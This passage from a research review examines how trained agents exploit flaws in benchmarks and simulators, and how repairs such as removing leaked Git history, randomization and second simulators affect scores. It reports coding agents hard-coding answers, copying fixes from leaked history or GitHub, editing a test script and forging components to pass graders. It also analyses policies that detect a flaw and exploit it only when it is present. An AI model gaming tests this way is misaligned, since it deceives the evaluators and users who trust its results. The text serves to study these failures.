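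The researchers considered the tests sound for 145 of the problems. On those problems, the reported percentages work out to nine programs that passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Two had answers written into the code. Three used heuristics, meaning partial methods such as solving small inputs properly and always returning 0 for large ones. The other four were genuine attempts that each failed a single held-out test, which can happen when a program mishandles an unusual input or runs too slowly. The check therefore caught real cases, but nearly half of the programs it flagged were genuine attempts.

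The held-out tests also missed some cases. Three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed every visible and held-out test because both sets of tests came from the same pool and left the same gaps in the inputs they covered. In another case, Gemini edited the testing script, but no held-out test could catch this because the program it submitted was correct. A language model that read the code did better. With GPT-5 as the judge, this method had one false positive on the sound problems and missed no known case, although the set used to compare judges had only 12 confirmed cases.

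The remaining nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. The three agents hard-coded answers in 9 of their 27 attempts at these problems, compared with 4 of 435 on the sound ones. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is large enough to suggest that rejecting correct answers encourages agents to exploit the tests.

### Coding benchmarks before and after a repair

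The clearest measurements of a patch come from benchmarks that ask an agent to fix a known problem in a real software project. The projects use Git, a system that records every past version of the files. In several benchmarks, the agent's copy contained later versions, including the one where the project's developers fixed the problem, so an agent could look up the answer with an ordinary command. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that agents could exploit all four of the agent benchmarks it used, through leaked history or web searches for solutions.

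*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 such tasks, with and without the leak. The repaired version has the same working files and lacks only the future history. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) found a similar leak in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. Commit0's maintainers then repaired the leak.

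| Benchmark | Model | Score with the leak | Score after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.15% | 50.10% |
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| Commit0 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |

The SWE-Bench Pro scores are more reliable than the Commit0 scores because each is an average over five runs of every task. Most models' SWE-Bench Pro scores hardly changed, but Qwen3-Coder Next dropped from slightly above Claude Opus 4.6 to below Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model in the same family as Opus. The Commit0 scores change in steps of about 6 points, which suggests only 16 tasks, so GPT-5.2-Codex may have solved just two fewer. MiniMax-M2.5's drop is harder to attribute to chance. Its running time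 also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as one would expect if it had been copying before.

A small drop in score after a repair does not show that the leak was harmless. Qwen3.6 27B lost less than 2 points when the researchers removed the future history. When they left the history in and told the model to inspect it, it scored 17 points higher than on the repaired version. The model had the same access to the history as the others but seldom used it unprompted.

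A drop in score can also understate how often a model used the leak. These are frozen-policy tests, since the models' weights did not change, but a coding agent that finds no answer in the history can try to write one, which the walker's stamping policy cannot do. GPT-5.4 displayed the exact fix in runs that solved 5.33% of the tasks, yet its score fell by only 3.32 points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a leading model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so on about two thirds of those tasks it had copied an answer that it could have produced itself.

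Newer models make this more common. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the revised benchmark with the network closed, but it had still downloaded the task's own repository in 25 runs when the network was open. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating on an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood about the rules. The downloads meet that standard if they supplied the answer, but they would barely affect the difference between scores before and after the repair.

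These benchmarks have also been patched over time. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes models learning to look up future versions while training on unrepaired copies, so the developers switched to repaired ones. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers removed the future history from one set of training tasks, but a later audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the project or the fix from GitHub instead. The developers then restricted which sites an agent could reach. Dan and colleagues cut off network access completely. Some agents that could no longer download a software component they needed forged one in a part of the system outside the code they were supposed to submit. The forgeries passed when the grader ran on the agent's own machine, but failed when the researchers copied only the submitted changes to a clean machine and graded them there.

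### Unknown flaws and repairs that change too much

Nobody can patch a flaw before finding it, a difficulty Jakobi also had with implementation aspects. The Commit0 leak went unnoticed until Zhong and colleagues compared the actions of different models and saw that MiniMax-M2.5 was reading Git history far more than the others. Asking a language model to look for suspicious behaviour may not help. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using Git history to find a fix on a related benchmark, it called this a routine step. It recognized the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit. Comparing models would also miss an exploit that every model used equally.

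Even when the flaw is known, a repair may change more than the flaw. The agency's article cites a test in which the company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks and their answers, and models' performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop may have come from losing legitimate reference material on the same site. *ImpossibleBench* shows the problem more directly, using tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, where reading the tests is an ordinary part of the work. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores but left other exploits open, such as writing code that recognizes a particular test and returns the answer it expects.

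Repairs can also raise scores. Dan and colleagues found that the old SWE-Bench Pro grader crashed when an agent had edited a certain kind of supporting file, even if the edit was correct. These crashes had caused 44 failed runs across two models, and none after the repair. If a team released this repair together with the one that blocked exploits and compared only the total scores, the gains from fair grading would hide some of the losses from blocked exploits. A narrower comparison, like the one with identical working files, avoids this.

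The designer decides which changes count as repairs. Dan and colleagues made it a rule not to alter a hidden test to match the instructions, because that would change what the benchmark measures. If an instruction was incomplete, they rewrote it and gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution. They kept the new wording only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests.

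## Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization is a way to deal with simulator flaws that nobody has found yet. Designers train or test a policy in many versions of a simulator, each with randomly drawn settings such as friction, limb mass and motor delay. If enough versions lack a particular flaw, an exploit that depends on it should no longer be the best way to score.

Testers can run a finished policy across the versions as a frozen-policy test, but nearly all the research concerns training across them.

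### What the training maximizes

Let ξ stand for one complete choice of settings and p(ξ) for the distribution from which the program draws it. Let J_ξ(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average in the version with settings ξ. Ordinary training maximizes J for a single ξ. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average across versions:

π* = arg max over π of E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ J_ξ(π) ]

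The program draws new settings at the start of each episode (one attempt at the task), and the learning algorithm otherwise works as usual. Peng and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm this way in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same objective to damping vibrations in a drivetrain.

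As in Jakobi's method, averaging penalizes a solution that relies on one setting, because the reward it earns there counts only as often as that setting comes up. But an exploit can still have the highest average if its reward is large enough. The walker's stamping would, for example, if half the versions had the contact error.

### When detecting the flaw pays best

Suppose an exploit scores 100 in versions that contain a flaw and 5 in versions that don't, while a legitimate policy scores 60 in every version. If a fraction q of the versions contain the flaw, the exploit averages 100q + 5(1 − q), or 5 + 95q. The legitimate policy has the higher average only if q is below 55/95, or about 58%.

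Training could also produce a third policy, which checks for the flaw, exploits it if it is present, and otherwise behaves legitimately. This switching policy averages 100q + 60(1 − q), or 60 + 40q.

| Policy | Flaw present | Flaw absent | Average if 30% of versions have the flaw | Average if 70% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 100 | 5 | 33.5 | 71.5 |
| Legitimate | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Switching | 100 | 60 | 72 | 88 |

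The switching policy beats the legitimate one whenever the flaw appears at all. Randomization can therefore favor a policy that detects the flaw, although the designers wanted one that ignores it. The invented walker could detect the contact error with a single stamp at the start of each episode. It would keep stamping if the stamp threw it forward and walk otherwise.

In practice, the policy will sometimes misidentify the version. Suppose it identifies the version correctly with probability a, scores 5 when it tries the exploit in a version without the flaw, and scores 60 when it misses a flaw. With the flaw in 30% of versions, its average is 21.5 + 50.5a, which beats the legitimate policy if a is above about 76%. With the flaw in only 1% of versions, detection has to be more than 99% accurate, and even perfect detection raises the average by just 0.4 points. Making a flaw rare therefore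 reduces but doesn't eliminate the incentive to detect it.

Another option is to train on the worst-scoring versions of the simulator instead of the plain average. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes methods for doing this. In the example, the worst-scoring versions are those without the flaw, where the exploit scores 5 and both of the other policies score 60. Perfect switching then has no advantage over legitimate behaviour, and switching with 80% accuracy is worse, at 49. He and Xu warn that training for the worst case gives up performance when real conditions are milder.

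A switching policy would behave well on a real floor without the error, so it might pass a transfer test. But it would still contain the exploit, and would use it if it wrongly detected the error. Testers could look for the exploit by comparing scores across versions. A score of 100 in some versions and 60 in the rest, which the average of 72 would hide, suggests that something unusual happens in the first group.

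### Memorized moves in Atari games

Video games provide the clearest demonstration that randomness can remove an exploit. The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets learning algorithms play Atari 2600 games. In its original form, nearly every game was deterministic, so the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. An algorithm could score well by memorizing a sequence, without learning to react to the screen.

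In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado and colleagues (2017) tested the Brute, an algorithm some of them had written to take advantage of this. It stores the histories it has tried and the rewards that followed, then replays the best one so far, occasionally inserting a random action to look for something better. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

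Their countermeasure was "sticky actions", in which the game has a 25% chance at each time step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorized sequence soon goes wrong, but a player who reacts to the screen can correct for the occasional repeat. The researchers trained the Brute and two conventional learning methods with and without sticky actions. One of the conventional methods, DQN, uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

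| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game. DQN never lost more than 11%, and the other conventional method lost between about 1% and 19%. This is good evidence for both the collapse and survival claims, because the researchers knew beforehand which method depended on determinism and retrained every method under the new conditions. However, the evidence covers only one kind of exploit, and the researchers designed the noise to disrupt it.

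Other kinds of randomness would have worked less well. Some researchers began each game with a random number of idle steps, but Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still deterministic after that, so methods like the Brute continue to do well. Random starts also don't rule out bugs that need a perfectly timed sequence, such as one in the game Q\*bert. Replacing some actions with random ones disrupts memorized sequences, but it can also ruin good play. In Q\*bert, one wrong jump sends the character off a pyramid. With sticky actions, a careful player can stop moving before reaching the edge, so a fatal repeat is unlikely.

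*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, made sticky actions the default. Sticky actions usually lowered scores somewhat, but Rainbow still outperformed DQN, the algorithm it improves on.

### Vanishing fireballs in a learned Doom

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an exploit in a simulator that was a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained one network to compress each image into a short list of numbers. A second network learned to predict the next list and whether the player would die. The researchers then trained an agent entirely inside these predictions before running it in the actual game.

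In some games in early experiments, the agent moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing. In others, its movements made fireballs disappear as they began to form. Neither trick works in the actual game. The agent's inputs included the internal state of the predicting network, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to a game engine's memory.

The researchers made these tricks harder by adding randomness. The predicting network gives a probability for each possible next step, and the program samples from those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often the program picks an unlikely step. The researchers trained agents at five temperatures and ran each agent 100 times in the actual game.

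| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play in the actual game averaged 210, so the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures did no better than chance there, despite nearly perfect scores in the model. The agent trained at 1.15 scored higher in the actual game than in the noisier model it trained in. The agent trained at 1.30 scored lower in the actual game than the one trained at 1.15, and Ha and Schmidhuber write that too much randomness makes the model too difficult to learn in.

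Raising the temperature disrupted tricks, but it also partly repaired the model. At 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent needed no trick to survive. Higher temperatures brought the fireballs back. The scores also don't show how often each agent still made fireballs disappear. Ha and Schmidhuber saw the exploit directly and then found a setting with much better transfer, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the exploit.

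### A robot arm and a robot hand

The best-known robot experiments are from the same period. Peng and colleagues trained a seven-joint arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 simulator settings, including the mass of every link in the arm, the puck's friction, the table's height, the sensor noise and the delay between actions. They did little to match the simulator to the real arm.

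A simple network trained without randomization failed in all 10 of its trials on the real arm. The same type of network trained with randomization succeeded in about two thirds of 12 trials. A network with memory did best, succeeding in 89% of 28 trials, and did about as well after the researchers stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck. They then trained more networks with memory, leaving out one kind of variation at a time. The success rate was 25% when training left out sensor noise and 29% when it used a fixed delay between actions.

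Peng and colleagues randomize the simulator partly because, they write, policies trained in a simulator tend to exploit its peculiarities. But they don't identify any exploit in the policies that failed. A real arm has delays and sensor noise, and a policy that has never dealt with them can fail without having exploited anything. In Jakobi's terms, such a policy is not base set robust. In one odd-looking strategy that did transfer, the arm pressed down on one side of the puck to tip it up slightly, then slid it into place.

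OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes Dactyl, a system that controlled a five-fingered, humanlike robot hand. The hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another, and the score was the number of successful turns in a row, up to 50. The researchers trained five policies, leaving out a different group of variations each time. "Unmodeled effects" here means delays, slack in the motors, lost tracking markers and small random forces on the block. Each policy had 10 trials on the real hand.

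| Variations during training | Median turns in a row | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 18.8 |
| All except sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| All except physical settings | 2 | 3.5 |
| All except unmodeled effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| None | 0 | 1.1 |

The researchers alternated between the policies on the same robot, so wear on the hand is unlikely to explain the differences. But they trained only one policy per row, and the best policy's trials ranged from 1 turn to 50. Its median was 50 in simulation and 13 on the real hand. The variations also increased the experience needed to learn to turn the block, from about 3 simulated years in the plain simulator to about 100 in the fully randomized one.

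Developers have automated parts of this method since then. He and Xu describe systems that widen the ranges as the policy improves, adjust them until simulated movements match real ones, or have a language model propose them. They conclude that teams still choose the ranges largely by trial and error.

### Policies that infer which version they are in

The OpenAI researchers also found evidence of the kind of detection that a switching policy would need. Dactyl's network had a memory that carried information from one moment to the next. After the hand had handled a block for five seconds, the researchers could predict from this memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. The network had not been trained to output the block's size, but it had learned to keep this information because the size differed between episodes and affected how best to move the fingers.

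In the plain simulator, a network without memory learned as fast and as well as one with memory. With the variations switched on, it did worse, and on the real hand it made a median of 3.5 turns, compared with 13 for the network with memory. So memory became useful when the policy had to cope with many versions of the simulator. A designer would want the policy to use memory to adapt to block size. The policy could detect a contact error that differed between versions in the same way, although nobody looked for such a case in Dactyl.

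Many robot designers now build in this ability deliberately. In one method that He and Xu describe, a four-legged robot estimates the properties of its surroundings from its recent movements and adapts its gait within a fraction of a second. In another, a humanoid robot walks outdoors using a network that adapts to its history of observations and actions without changing its weights. Both policies were trained on simulated variation and would be less useful if they didn't adapt to the conditions they were in. Designers who want that adaptability can't remove the memory to prevent switching.

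### Transfer without randomization, and failure with it

Two studies from 2020 questioned whether randomization contributed as much as these results suggest. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained walking policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, in a simulator with fixed physical settings. The policies worked on the real robot, although earlier researchers had failed to transfer similar gaits directly to a Laikago. The real robot trotted with an extra 10 kilograms on its back using one policy, and kept its balance with 8 kilograms using another, in a gait that moves both legs on one side together.

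Xie and colleagues then made the design more like the earlier one. They removed the body's velocity from one policy's inputs and made the motor control four times as stiff for another. Both policies failed on the real robot, even when trained with randomized mass, inertia, motor control and delay. Without velocity information, the robot could not control its sideways drift and often fell over.

Randomization did help with long delays. A policy trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds tolerated 32, compared with 17 for a policy trained without them. But the real robot's delay was usually under 4 milliseconds, so the extra tolerance wasn't needed. Randomizing the full set of physical settings made the trotting policy more cautious and lowered its top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres a second.

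A policy trained in one fixed simulator is therefore not necessarily an exploit, and a policy that fails after randomized training may have a design problem unrelated to exploitation. The Laikago's reward may also have made exploits unlikely, because it measured how closely the robot followed a rough sketch of a normal gait. A movement like the walker's stamping would have scored badly.

*Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared randomization with a much simpler method, which keeps the simulator's settings fixed and pushes the simulated robot and objects with small random forces at every step. Depending on the task, the simpler method required choosing 7 to 13 ranges instead of 31 to 67, and tuning it took a few hours instead of the several days needed for full randomization. The counts below are for policies without memory and are calculated from the reported success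 rates.

| Task for a real robot arm | No variation | Randomized settings | Random forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point above a table | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Push a block to a target | 4 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
| Tilt a plate so that an object slides to a target | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse, because they had deliberately limited the tuning for each task and no method did best on every measure. Unlike Dactyl's, their policies with memory mostly did worse than those without it, possibly because episodes of six to eight seconds left too little time to work out the settings. Randomization therefore doesn't always produce a policy that can tell versions apart.

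The success of random forces is also weak evidence about exploits. The forces make a policy cope with unexpected movements, but they leave any error in the simulator's code in place in every episode. They would stop the walker's stamping only if the stamping needed more precise timing than they allowed.

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, isolated the effect of randomization more carefully, using a simulated pendulum. A second simulator with a different mass and rod length stood in for the real system. They varied only how much data the learner had from that second simulator and how widely the training varied the mass and length. They trained ten policies for each combination, 250 in all.

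Scores in this task are negative, and closer to zero is better. With no data and no variation, the policies averaged −771. In ten further runs, the variation was wide enough to include the true mass and length, but the average was −749, too close to −771 to count as an improvement. Using ten short recordings from the second simulator to estimate the mass and length raised the average to −344 without any variation. Variation without data did help significantly when the researchers made the simulators differ more.

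Rizvi and Tomar limit their conclusion to systems whose important properties can be measured. Their two simulators used the same equations with different numbers, so their experiment didn't test errors in the equations. For the same reason, the training simulator contained no faulty physics for a policy to exploit.

### Better transfer is not the same as removing an exploit

Randomization can improve transfer even when training has no score to exploit. *AffordSim* (2026) tested robot models that learn by imitating simulated demonstrations, with no reward. One model, Pi 0.5, picked up a banana and put it on a plate in 5 of 10 real trials when the demonstrations varied the background, the lighting and the positions of the objects. Without the variation in position, it succeeded in 1 of 10. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera position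 and the table height produced the largest gains. Exposure to more varied scenes can explain such improvements, so a higher success rate on a real robot is weak evidence that randomization has removed an exploit.

The usual measure of transfer cannot separate the two effects. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's expected reward in simulation and in reality:

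G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

They warn that a policy can do very well in simulation by abusing inaccuracies. Such a policy would have a large gap between its simulated and real scores. But a legitimate gait that scores 100 in simulation and 5 on a slippery real floor has the same gap as an exploit with those scores. A policy that does equally badly in both places has no gap.

A cart-pole experiment on real hardware shows how the two problems can need different solutions. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a policy to swing a pendulum upright by moving its cart back and forth. The policy worked in simulation, where the reward did not penalize rapid voltage switching and the wheels could not break. On the real cart, it switched the motor's voltage violently, in one case from about −6.5 to 9 volts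 within 0.02 seconds. The cart slipped and broke a plastic wheel in less than two seconds.

Xu and Tran addressed the damaging switching directly with a filter that smoothed the voltage during both training and use. Policies trained without randomization still could not get the real pendulum close to upright. The only policy that succeeded had trained with three motor settings that varied by up to 5%. Policies trained with more settings and wider ranges failed. These policies differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show exactly why only one succeeded, but the randomization seems to have helped with the remaining differences between the simulator and the cart.

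To measure whether randomization removes an exploit, researchers would need an exploit they can recognize. They could train many policies with and without randomization, run them in a version of the simulator that still contains the flaw, and count how often the exploit appears. A test on a real robot without the flaw would miss a switching policy, which would use the exploit only where the flaw was present. The Atari experiment came close to this design, because the Brute was built to depend on determinism.

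## Moving to a second simulator or to a real robot

Domain randomization changes the numbers in a simulator's equations but usually leaves the equations alone, so an exploit that depends on the equations can work in every randomized version. The robotic fish of Maloney and colleagues is an example, because its simulated thrust F depends only on the tail's speed v:

v = A · 2πf and F ∝ v²

A is the size of the stroke and f is the number of strokes per second. A 30-degree stroke once a second and a 5-degree flutter six times a second give the same tail speed, and therefore the same thrust. The researchers varied the fluid coefficients by up to 20% during training, but this changes the thrust of both strokes in the same proportion. Limiting the motor's speed doesn't remove the flutter either, because a policy can make its strokes smaller and more frequent at the same speed.

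In real water, thrust also depends on the swirls left by earlier strokes. A simulator that tracks the water could give the two strokes different thrust, although such simulators are slow. Switching to one would change the form of the physics, which adjusting the first simulator's coefficients cannot do.

Lei, Zhou and colleagues make the same argument about walking robots in *PolySim* (2025). Every randomized copy of a simulator keeps the same contact solver (the routine that computes the forces between touching bodies), method of stepping time forward and model of the motors. A second engine usually differs in all three, so the invented walker's stamping would probably fail there even if nobody had noticed the contact error. But because many things change at once, a failure doesn't show which difference caused it.

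The idea predates current robot learning. Boeing and Braunl (2012), in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, ran several physics simulators side by side while evolving controllers, so that the differences between the simulators supplied the variation. *Bridging the Reality Gap* applies the idea directly to exploits. It describes a ball-kicking motion for the small humanoid robot Nao, evolved using two simulators with different weaknesses, so that a motion that exploited one should have scored badly in the other. The kick transferred to the real robot reasonably well.

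### Humanoid policies in four simulators

Lei and colleagues trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to copy 14 reference motions. They used three simulators for training and kept a fourth, MuJoCo, for testing. They matched friction, masses and motor settings as closely as they could, so the remaining differences came largely from how each simulator computes motion. An attempt counted as a success if the average position error of the robot's body parts never exceeded half a metre.

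| Trained in | Success in IsaacGym | Success in IsaacSim | Success in Genesis | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| IsaacSim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

The policies were nearly perfect in the simulator they trained in and much worse in the others. Some may have relied on quirks of the contact physics, but the researchers don't identify any exploit, and success required following the motion closely. If ordinary policies fail this often, failure in a second simulator is weak evidence of exploitation. Suppose that 12% of legitimate policies still succeed when moved from Genesis to MuJoCo, and that 2% of exploits do (the 2% is invented). A pass then multiplies the odds that a policy is legitimate by 6, while a failure multiplies them by about 0.9.

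Training in all three simulators at once raised success in MuJoCo to 56%. That is 53 percentage points higher than training in IsaacSim alone, the comparison Lei and colleagues emphasize, but only 6 points higher than training in IsaacGym alone. Training in IsaacSim and Genesis together gave 10%, slightly less than Genesis alone, so the choice of simulators mattered as well as the number. The researchers also compared their method with ordinary domain randomization, but only on one motion. Policies trained with randomization in one simulator succeeded in MuJoCo 10% of the time, while a policy trained in all three succeeded every time.

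The order of training also mattered, because a policy trained in one simulator after another partly lost what it had learned in the earlier ones. This complicates the retraining test, since a policy that learns to work in a second simulator may no longer work in the first.

Every policy that Lei and colleagues deployed on a real G1 worked. But they had also added ordinary randomization to the training, and they don't report how policies trained in a single simulator did on the robot, so it is unclear how much the extra simulators helped.

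Cross-simulator results also vary in research on self-driving cars. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) cites a comparison that ran many test scenarios for a pedestrian detector in two simulators and got inconsistent results about safety violations. In Duckietown's *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles*, models trained in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, could be tested in a simpler one to roughly estimate their real-world performance. Training in the simpler simulator and testing in CARLA worked much less well, and neither direction was reliable enough to replace tests on a real vehicle.

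### When simulators share an error

Biologists and philosophers have argued about a similar use of multiple models since the 1960s. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins pointed out that a result from one simplified model of a population might come from the simplification. If several models with different simplifications all give the result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher William Wimsatt later extended this reasoning, known as robustness analysis, to measurements and experiments, and warned that methods can be less independent than they look.

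Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models guarantees a result only if at least one of the models is true. Modellers usually know that all their models are false in some respect, so the agreement may come from something the models share rather than from the world.

To run fast, physics engines typically simplify contact in similar ways. Aljalbout and colleagues list contact at single points, simplified friction, and springs and dampers in place of deforming material. A gait that depends on one of these simplifications could therefore earn reward in two engines that share no code. The fish's flutter would likewise work in any engine that computes thrust only from the tail's current speed.

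Different simulators may not be independent. IsaacGym and IsaacSim both come from Nvidia and both use PhysX, the engine in which Zhou and colleagues found the error that threw objects out of baskets. Yet policies transferred poorly between the two, so sharing an engine doesn't make simulators interchangeable. The result of testing an exploit in a second simulator depends mainly on whether that simulator contains the particular error the exploit needs, and poor transfer of other policies doesn't show whether it does.

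The mathematical argument in *PolySim* depends on the same point. Write J_real(π) for the reward that policy π earns on average in reality, and J_mix(π) for its average reward in a weighted mixture of simulators. Lei and colleagues show that

|J_real(π) − J_mix(π)| ≤ C · d(real, mix)

where C is a constant and d is the distance between the real physics and the mixture's physics in the situation where they differ most. They conclude that a mixture can have a smaller gap than any single simulator, but they assume that some mixture is closer to reality than every single simulator is.

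This assumption is reasonable if the simulators go wrong in different situations. Suppose one engine adds 4 joules of excess energy in hard landings but gets sliding right, and a second engine gets landings right but adds 4 joules in sliding. An even mixture is wrong by 2 joules on average in each situation, so its worst error is half as large. If both engines add 4 joules in hard landings, every mixture of them does too. The proof's assumption therefore excludes the case that worried Orzack and Sober. A team that suspects a solution exploits how the simulator handles contact would learn more from one engine with a very different contact model than from three with similar ones.

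### Ten policies on the Open Ant

A real robot shares none of a simulator's approximations, so it is the natural next test for a policy that must work in the physical world. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a small four-legged robot with eight motors, modelled on a simulated "ant" that many researchers use to compare learning algorithms. The robot has to walk back and forth across a circle and is rewarded for progress in the current direction.

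They trained 2,304 policies in MuJoCo with different learning settings and no domain randomization. They then chose ten policies with simulated speeds spread evenly between 13 and 23 centimetres a second, the top of the range, and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes without further learning. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest policy in simulation came only sixth on the robot.

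All ten policies passed the test of walking the right way, as did the Laikago policies that Xie and colleagues trained without randomization. The simulated scores were much less useful for choosing the best policy. Picking the top scorer out of thousands favours policies whose scores the simulator happens to overstate, even if none of them does anything a designer would reject. The robot's power cable may also have caused some of the change in ranking, because it tripped some policies more than others.

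In early experiments, the same researchers had encountered a real exploit that closely resembles the invented walker's stamping. Training produced policies that rapidly jittered the robot's feet, which moved the simulated robot forward and earned a high reward but did not move the real robot. Lupu and colleagues then sent rapid commands directly to the simulated motors, without a policy, and watched whether the body slid along the floor. They adjusted two settings that control the softness and damping of contact until the sliding stopped.

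This check is useful because it tests the suspected mechanism directly. A policy can fail on a robot for many reasons, but a simulated body that slides when its feet vibrate has a specific fault. The ten policies apparently came from the repaired simulator, so their success doesn't show how often exploits would have appeared without the repair. Lupu and colleagues give no figures for the earlier policies.

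### Policies trained inside a learned simulator

Some simulators are neural networks that learn to predict a robot's next state from recordings, much like the learned version of Doom. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published simulator of this kind for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and trained it on ten released recordings of 20 seconds each. Singh then trained policies inside three rebuilt versions and tested them in a separate MuJoCo model of the robot, also built by Singh, which the paper calls "physics". No policy ran on a real ANYmal, so this was a test across simulators.

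The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside the learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes in MuJoCo. A policy trained in the original developers' released simulator earned less reward during training but fell in only 10% of its MuJoCo episodes.

The MuJoCo model might have been impossible to walk in. To check for this, Singh had required in advance that the original developers' own walking policy work there, and it fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. This control doesn't prove that every good gait would work in MuJoCo, but without it the 80 falls would have been hard to interpret.

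Singh also found out why the results differed so much. The recordings contained no falls, so the network meant to predict them had no examples to learn from. When Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true history leading up to a real fall, they predicted it in at most 12% of cases. The failed policies had also moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the developers' policy did. Since falling carried almost no penalty in these simulators, training did little to discourage it. Singh describes this as model exploitation, and these findings support that description much better than the falls alone would.

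In a later comparison of nine simulators, two produced policies that never fell in MuJoCo because they stood still. Singh's first scoring method, which used the original reward, ranked these policies third and fourth. Singh then introduced a score for following the commanded speed and direction, on which standing still earned 0.069 and the developers' policy earned 0.942.

A more accurate simulator did not necessarily produce better policies. Singh trained a new simulator on 6 million steps of MuJoCo data, and it predicted MuJoCo's physics better than the released simulator did at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But the developers' policy, which hardly ever fell in MuJoCo, fell in 39% of episodes in the new simulator and in none in the released one. Singh also made 18 copies of the released simulator and trained each a little further on MuJoCo data. All 18 became more accurate over 1 and 8 steps,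 but 13 produced policies that mostly failed to walk. Running the developers' policy in each simulator predicted which ones would produce walking policies better than short-range accuracy did. A team choosing a second simulator could likewise start by running a policy it already knows is good.

### Making transfer an objective

Tests on a robot are slow and can damage it, so a team can't try every candidate. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed the transferability approach for this situation, and Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis later recommended it. The approach uses a few real trials to predict how much each untried controller's behaviour on the robot would differ from its behaviour in simulation. The evolutionary search then selects for both a high simulated score and a small predicted difference.

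About ten real trials were enough in each of the original experiments, one with a four-legged robot and one based on Jakobi's T-maze.

The method keeps the two objectives separate because they can conflict. For the invented walker, the predictions might look like this:

| Gait | Simulated speed | Predicted difference on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stamping | 4.0 m/s | 90% |
| Ordinary walk | 1.5 m/s | 20% |
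| Slow shuffle | 0.7 m/s | 5% |
| Stiff-legged walk | 1.2 m/s | 40% |

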